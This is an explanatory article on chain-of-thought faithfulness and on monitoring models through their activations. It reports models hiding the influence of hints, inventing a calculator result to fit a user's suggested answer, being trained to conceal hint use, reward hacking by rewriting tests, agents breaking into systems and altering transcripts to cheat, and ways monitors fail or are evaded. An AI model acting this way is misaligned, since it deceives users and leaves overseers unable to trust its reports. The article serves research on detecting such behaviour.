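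Young also searched for keywords in the models' reasoning and final answers, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. Final answers could also omit the hint just because they are short, and a keyword such as "professor" can appear in a sentence that dismisses the professor's opinion. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

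### Incomplete or unfaithful

When written reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the rest of it can still be relevant to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that written reasoning has to compress a computation spread over many components, so it will always leave out some causes. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from unfaithfulness, where the text doesn't reflect the model's actual reasoning.

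They gave three small models hinted questions and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the switched responses didn't mention the hint. They then replaced the reasoning in those responses with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The reasoning had therefore helped produce the original answers in those cases. In the example of the temple mounds, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write that the Hohokam built them, and that false claim might then lead to the answer. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of the hint's effect passes through the text, supports this possibility.

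The Alignment Forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives a similar account. On this view, the hint nudges many small choices during the reasoning, rather than leading the model to fix its answer first and justify it afterwards. Each step still looks plausible. The written steps would then be causes of the answer, but they would hide why the model took them.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is less convincing. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one out of k responses would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% with k = 16, which they take as a sign that the shorter samples were merely incomplete. But if a model mentions the hint with probability p, the chance is roughly

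1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each response independently has a probability p = 0.1 of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of k = 16 responses mentions it is 81%, although nine out of ten responses still omit it. A user normally sees one response. The calculation shows that the model can mention the hint, but not why it usually doesn't. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or black squares.

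### Three maths problems in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In these experiments, researchers have to infer the hint's influence from a change in the answer. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace that influence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They compared one problem the model can solve with two versions of a problem it can't.

| Problem | What Claude writes | Where the number comes from, according to the graph |
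|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | The correct square root | The square root of 64 |
| cos(23423) | A value it says it got from a calculator | No visible calculation |
| cos(23423), to be multiplied by 5, where the user suggests 4 as the final answer | 0.8, which it then multiplies by 5 | The suggested 4, divided by 5 |

In the first case, the important connections run forwards from the number in the question to its root. In the second, Claude's claim to have used a calculator is false because it has none, and the graph contains no path that computes a cosine. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. They allow that the graph may have missed something, such as a tendency to favour numbers near 1 and −1 because cosines are often close to them.

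In the third case, Claude works backwards from the user's answer of 4. Features for that 4 and for the 5 that Claude is about to multiply by together activate a feature for 4/5 = 0.8. Claude then presents 0.8 as the cosine, multiplies it by 5 and gets 4. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755 and the product about 3.78, so the invented value is close enough to look reasonable.

Interventions on the model support this account. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Claude's response away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the user's suggestion, Claude's written reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at the suggested number. On the square root problem, Claude always calculated that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing.

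Testing the model with different suggestions shows that its conclusion depends on the user, and this requires no access to its activations. The graph adds the mechanism, including that the model chose the intermediate number to fit the conclusion. It doesn't explain why Claude attended to the suggestion, because these graphs don't trace how attention patterns form. Lindsey and colleagues also knew roughly what they were looking for. They leave open whether faithful and unfaithful reasoning have signatures that hold across prompts and could be used to tell them apart automatically.

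### Inference, faithfulness and honesty

Claude really does divide 4 by 5, and its next step depends on the result. A detector for inference could therefore respond strongly even though Claude is dishonest in presenting the result as a cosine it calculated. Whether a model infers its answer is a separate question from whether its stated steps caused the answer (faithfulness) and whether it misrepresents how it got there (honesty). An innocent mistake doesn't count as misrepresentation.

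A model can correctly report why it chose an answer without having derived that answer from the question. In an experiment by Chua and Evans, Google's reasoning model wrote that its own calculation favoured option A, but that it had to select the option marked with a black square. The mark caused the answer, and the model openly gave it as the reason.

After Claude added 36 and 59, it described a carry that it hadn't used. As far as anyone can tell, the only thing wrong with this explanation was that it didn't match how Claude had computed the answer.

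The clearest example for honesty comes from *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), in which text planted in the model's reasoning tells it to leave out an expected element of its answer. One such instruction is to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, and in a more extreme version the reason is hatred of humans. The planted text influenced the models' answers, but the models tended not to disclose this. Suppose a model reasons from this instruction to a list of physicists without Einstein, then tells the user that he didn't fit the request. The answer follows from an intermediate step and the written step caused it, yet the explanation is false. The example is slightly artificial, because the model didn't write the planted thought and might not treat it as its own.

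Hint experiments mostly measure faithfulness. When a response omits the hint, its stated steps leave out a cause of the answer. To call the omission dishonest, researchers would also need evidence that the model had an internal record of the hint's influence, which is one reason to look at its activations.

### Reading motivated reasoning from activations

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model justifies a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. They tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model appeared to have given already, or a tag naming the correct choice.

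They asked each question without a hint, then once more for each option, with a hint for that option. Suppose the model answers A when there is no hint. If a hint for B makes it answer B, the response is motivated. If it still answers A, the response is resistant. If the hint is for A and the model answers A, the response is aligned. Motivated and aligned responses both end with the hinted option, so they are hard to tell apart.

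The probes were nonlinear classifiers called Recursive Feature Machines. One set read the residual stream just before the model began to reason, and another read it at the end. For comparison, GPT-5-nano received the prompt, the complete reasoning, the final answer and a description of the hint, and judged how likely it was that the hint had changed the answer. To focus on unacknowledged hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed responses that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", except where the hint was the model's own apparent answer.

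Probes applied before the model had written anything distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. Probes applied at the end did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a small one for Llama. Predicting in advance whether a response would be motivated rather than either aligned or resistant was harder, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.82. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models*, an earlier study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, found similar signals early in the reasoning and at its end.

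Other probes predicted which option the hint had favoured. In layer 20 of Qwen, on MMLU questions with an expert's opinion, their accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to nearly the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The late rise can't be explained only by the probes detecting the final answer, because accuracy at the end was also high when the model resisted the hint. This shows that the hint is available to the model when it answers, but not that the model represents having relied on it.

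### What the probes may have learned

The presence of a hint can't explain the main result, since every motivated and every aligned response comes after a hint and gives the hinted answer. This control is well chosen, but aligned answers are still much more likely to be correct than motivated ones.

Suppose a model solves 80% of four-option questions without a hint, and is equally likely to switch to any hinted option that differs from its own answer. Its aligned answers are right 80% of the time, but its motivated answers are right only about 7% of the time, because most of them replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A detector given only whether the final answer was correct would separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.87, so the probes may have partly learned to recognise wrong answers. Comparing only responses that end in a wrong answer would remove this difference, but the paper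 reports no such test.

A probe could also rely on the model's uncertainty. Models probably follow hints more often on questions that are hard for them, so a probe could predict a motivated response from the question's difficulty before the model writes any justification. Such a prediction would be useful for monitoring, but it would not be evidence of an internal signature of rationalisation.

The comparison with GPT-5-nano also gives the probes an advantage. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained the probes on labelled examples from the same model, question set and type of hint, while GPT-5-nano is a small model that received only instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labelled responses would be a fairer baseline, and a stronger monitor might recognise more of the wrong answers and weak arguments. The text baseline matters because probes may depend on clues in the text. *Linear probes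 rely on textual evidence* reports that removing text that revealed the behaviour lowered the AUROC of linear probes by 8 to 38 points in tests of sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51, close to chance. Mirtaheri and Belkin's keyword filter should reduce this problem, but reasoning can reveal a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

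There is no evidence yet that the probes transfer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained a separate probe for each combination of model, question set and hint, and they don't report how well a probe for expert opinions detects the influence of metadata. They also didn't intervene on the activations that the probes use. Such an intervention seems feasible, since *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports successful steering along directions related to faithfulness in middle and late layers. Weakening the signal that the probes detect would show whether the model then keeps its original answer, acknowledges the hint, or only writes something different.

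A model trained to hide its use of hints provides a more controlled case. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar rewarded Gemma 3 1B for using hints without mentioning them. The trained model never mentioned a hint, and it answered 98% of hinted questions correctly, compared with 38% of questions without hints. They then looked for activity in the trained model that interpretability tools built for the original model could not reconstruct. Most of this activity was in layers 20 to 23, and its pattern was nearly the same for right and wrong hints (r = 0.971).

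Singhal and Kumar take this similarity as proof that the model had learned a general mechanism for concealment, but it could also arise if the model had learned to format every answer in the same way. They found that the hint-specific part of the change was about a tenth the size of the total change, and they couldn't distinguish reading the hint from harmless changes of format with their tools. They could locate where training had changed the model but could not isolate the part that used the hint, even though they had the original model for comparison and knew the hidden cause.

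## Internal signals as a check on reasoning

A monitor can be useful before anyone fully understands the signal it relies on. If some property of a model's activations reliably accompanied faulty or dishonest reasoning, a developer could measure it on every answer and have a person review the suspicious ones. Researchers have built such monitors to detect wrong steps in solutions and cheating on programming tasks. They have also trained models to describe activations in plain English.

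### A graph for every step

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to judge each step of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's chain of thought from the computation that produced it. Their method has four stages.

1. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP using interpretable features. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active for any token.
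2. At the last token of a step, such as "5 + 9 = 14", they build an attribution graph that leads back from the model's most likely next tokens.
3. They keep the parts of the graph that account for about 80% of the influence and reduce them to a list of numbers. These include how many features remain, how strongly they are active, which layers they are in, how densely they connect, and how confident the model is of its next token.
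4. A classifier made of many small decision trees learns from labelled steps to predict whether a step is wrong.

The list of numbers doesn't include what the features mean, so the classifier can't test whether an addition feature was active during an addition. It can only learn patterns, such as that mistakes are more common when one feature is unusually strong.

The tasks were logical expressions built from "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K word problems. For the logical and arithmetic expressions, a larger Llama model judged each step, and a program checked whether the step preserved the expression's value. The researchers kept only steps where both checks agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They discarded everything after the first mistake, because a later step can be correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

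| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC, best method using output scores | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.529 | 0.759 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.542 | 0.925 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.702 |

The graph classifier did best on every task. Logistic regression on the same numbers scored 0.764, 0.895 and 0.738, so the advantage doesn't depend on the decision trees.

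The linear probe also serves as a rough surface baseline. Its input was the average activation over a step, and on logical expressions and GSM8K it worked best at the token embeddings, before the first layer. Averaging embeddings is similar to counting words, so the low scores suggest that a step's wording is a weak indicator of whether the step is correct. However, an average is a crude summary of a step, so an attention probe like the one Boppana and colleagues used might close some of the gap.

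### What the graph classifier detects

The graph's shape contributes least, although Zhao and colleagues describe the numbers as a "structural fingerprint" of the computation. On arithmetic, the AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.909 without the measures of shape, and to 0.883 without the strength and influence of the features.

The researchers also built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question. The AUROC was 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.703 on GSM8K. The GSM8K result is as good as the one after the step, so the classifier apparently got no information from the step itself. It may have detected that the model had reached a hard part of the problem. On arithmetic the step did add information, and the classifier still outperformed the other methods among expressions of equal length, so the difficulty of long expressions can't explain the whole result.

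The classifier transferred poorly. The rows in this table show the training task and the columns show the AUROC on each test task.

| Trained on | Logical expressions | Arithmetic expressions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

Two of the scores are below 0.5, so the classifier tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than wrong ones. On arithmetic and GSM8K, a classifier trained on all three tasks did almost as well as classifiers trained on each task alone. One monitor can therefore cover several tasks, but there is no evidence that it would detect mistakes on a task missing from its training data.

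### Two repaired mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct errors. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication. The researchers found a very active feature in the last layer of the graph for that step, which they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and let the model continue from the same point, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

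The model made its other mistake on −(5 + 4 × 9). It correctly reached 41, then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead.

Both repairs show that the features affect which operation the model writes next, but they are weaker evidence that the classifier had found the cause of the error. A last-layer feature that promotes the word "multiply" would have this effect wherever the model was about to multiply, including where multiplying is correct. The researchers also knew what the model should have done. They call the result a proof of concept. To show that the method can repair reasoning in general, they would need to test it on many more errors and try the same intervention on correct steps.

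### A correct step can still mislead

The labels in this study record whether a step is correct, but not whether the model used it to reach its answer. When Llama multiplied too early, it made a mistake, but nothing suggests that it misrepresented what it was doing. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it described carrying a 1, which is correct arithmetic but not the method it had used.

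For hinted answers, a correctness check would catch some rationalisations and miss others. If the hint favours a wrong option, the justification has to contain a false claim or a bad inference, such as the claim that the Hohokam built temple mounds, which a good verifier could find. If the hint favours the right option, every step of the justification can be true, even when the model would have given the same answer without any of them. A developer checking whether a leaked answer key has inflated a test score is mostly looking for right answers of this kind.

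Building a monitor for dishonesty therefore requires labelled examples of dishonesty. Some come from experiments with hints, as they did for the rationalisation probes. Others come from programming tasks, because researchers can see when a program passes its tests without doing what the user asked.

### Detecting reward hacking

A model is reward hacking when it satisfies the measure it is scored on without doing the intended task. An agent asked to fix a bug, for example, might rewrite the tests so its broken program passes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. It counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of their runs.

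These rates are based on a broad definition of cheating, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution word for word when told to solve the problem. Copying is retrieval, and it counts as cheating here only because the model had been told to work out the answer. Reasoning about hidden tests is much milder than stealing an answer key.

Like Hong and colleagues, Goodfire's researchers looked for an internal signal by computing a difference-in-means direction, but they used simple synthetic code examples. They then looked for web text that produced the strongest signal. One passage describes manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes a machine learning system that hid information in an image so that it could cheat at reconstructing it later.

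Neither passage resembles a synthetic programming exercise, so the direction seems to represent something like gaming a measure, not just a pattern in code. But both passages describe cheating by others. A monitor based on the direction might also respond when an agent reads about cheating, warns a user that a test is easy to exploit, or considers a shortcut and rejects it. The monitor's false alarm rate should be measured on these cases. They also matter for the title's claim that models "know" when they are cheating, because a model can represent the concept of cheating without believing that it is cheating.

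According to Goodfire, the probes catch cheating that language models miss when they read the chain of thought, and they generalize well beyond their training data. A probe also needs less computation than a second language model, because it does only a small calculation on activations the model has already produced, while the second model has to read the whole transcript. Transcripts may also be unreliable. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, and some tried to alter their own transcripts.

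A probe has to keep working as the model changes. Nabi found that the direction separating maths from factual questions turned considerably after reinforcement learning. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its monitor tracks how a simplified summary of the activations changes as a coding model writes. The researchers prepared the monitor on an early version of the model, without showing it any of the model's own reward hacking. After reinforcement learning had made reward hacking more common, the unchanged monitor still detected the hacking and identified where it occurred.

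The same work also used the internal signal to guide training, which increased the share of answers that succeeded without hacking. However, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a model against a monitor can weaken the signal, because the model may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

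### Translating activations into sentences

A probe tests for one property that somebody has chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool for situations where researchers don't yet know what to look for. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training reduces the squared distance

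‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original vector, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. Leaving something important out of the description makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. For the Claude models in the study, the reconstructions eventually captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so little of the information depended on the exact wording.

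In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned correctly but gave a misleading report. The user asked it to do a calculation with a code tool, which testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, which left the user to assume that the tool had produced that number. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original question. Checking only whether the answer was correct would not have revealed the misleading report.

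The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

In another case, Claude's written calculations kept giving 24, but it repeatedly answered 48. The researchers had suspected that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. If so, a large model behaved like the small networks that computed a correct sum and then gave a stored wrong one.

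### Thoughts missing from the text

The tool is most useful when a model's text omits something that affects its answer. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the tool's descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited those descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. They reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to Claude's activations at one token of the system prompt. Odd answers became more common, and the change was larger than with a random vector. Since the edit concerned the reward and not the choice of number, this is fairly good evidence that Claude's representation of the reward influenced its answer. The behaviour is fragile,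 though, and apparently doesn't occur through the model's public interface.

They also looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten, Claude's own text never mentioned it. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations. Both were about designing evaluations, and that subject had triggered the flag. A cheating monitor that responds to discussions of cheating would make the same kind of error.

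The descriptions contain many false claims. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of such invented details stayed roughly constant throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

Reading the text lets researchers check the verbaliser's claims about it, but not a claim that Claude suspects a test. The verbaliser may also draw conclusions that the original model never drew. Interventions can help, but when researchers edited a description to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", the steering worked only about half the time. The measure of test awareness isn't calibrated, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

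The method also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. This makes it impractical to cover transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. In the rigged tool case, the researchers used the descriptions to form a hypothesis and then tested it with an attribution graph. That seems the right way to use the descriptions, since the verbaliser invents details.

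### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a model rationalises 2% of its answers, and a probe catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are rationalised and the probe catches 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800. Only 180 of its 670 alarms are right, or about 27%. In general,

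share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of answers that are rationalised, d is the share of those that the probe catches, and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags.

If the model rationalised half its answers, 95% of the same probe's alarms would be correct. Many experiments deliberately create this kind of balance, for instance by giving a model misleading hints, so their results can make a monitor look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. An AUROC doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is.

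To catch 95% of the wrong steps in arithmetic, the graph classifier had to flag 37% of the correct ones. Since only 1.2% of the steps were wrong, about 3% of the flagged steps would be errors. To catch the same share on GSM8K, it had to flag 80% of the correct steps, and about 8% of the flagged steps would be errors, compared with 6.6% if steps were flagged at random.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. The contamination audit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B used a high threshold, acting only on scores above those of 99% of clean questions. In the invented example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% for half the alarms to be correct, assuming the probe still caught 90% of rationalised answers.

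The developer could also combine monitors. Suppose a language model reads the chain of thought and has the same error rates as the probe. If the two monitors make mistakes independently, and the developer investigates only when both raise an alarm, the combination catches 81% of the rationalised answers and wrongly flags 0.25% of the rest. About 87% of the joint alarms are correct. Real monitors probably won't make mistakes independently, because a confusing question can mislead both. The combination also works only if the chain of thought contains relevant evidence.

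### Less written reasoning to compare with

That evidence is becoming scarcer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

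In May, UK AISI had written that existing oversight methods largely worked but depended on properties that might not last, such as reasoning in text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the December findings, finds that some of these properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons why chains of thought may become harder to monitor. Models that are better at predicting text after pretraining are also better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling the content of its chain of thought. Neither ability proves that a model hides anything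 in normal use. OpenAI calls them imperfect proxies, but still expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

Internal checks become more valuable when a model reasons without writing, because there is less else to examine, but they also become harder to validate. The graph classifier learned from written steps that a judge could mark as right or wrong, and a model that gives only its final answer provides no such steps. Boppana and colleagues could call some reasoning performative because they could compare a probe's prediction with the written text. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that examine a model's internal representations as a promising backstop, but one not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

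Some tests of what influenced a model's answer don't need written reasoning. Researchers can add a hint or rig a tool and see whether the answer changes. They can also swap an intermediate result inside the model. For example, if a model answers radon when asked which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, replacing 86 with 79 should make it answer gold. Such a swap is much harder to design for a competition problem that takes a student 40 minutes. The problem may have several solutions, each with many intermediate results, and without written reasoning researchers have no indication of which solution the model used.
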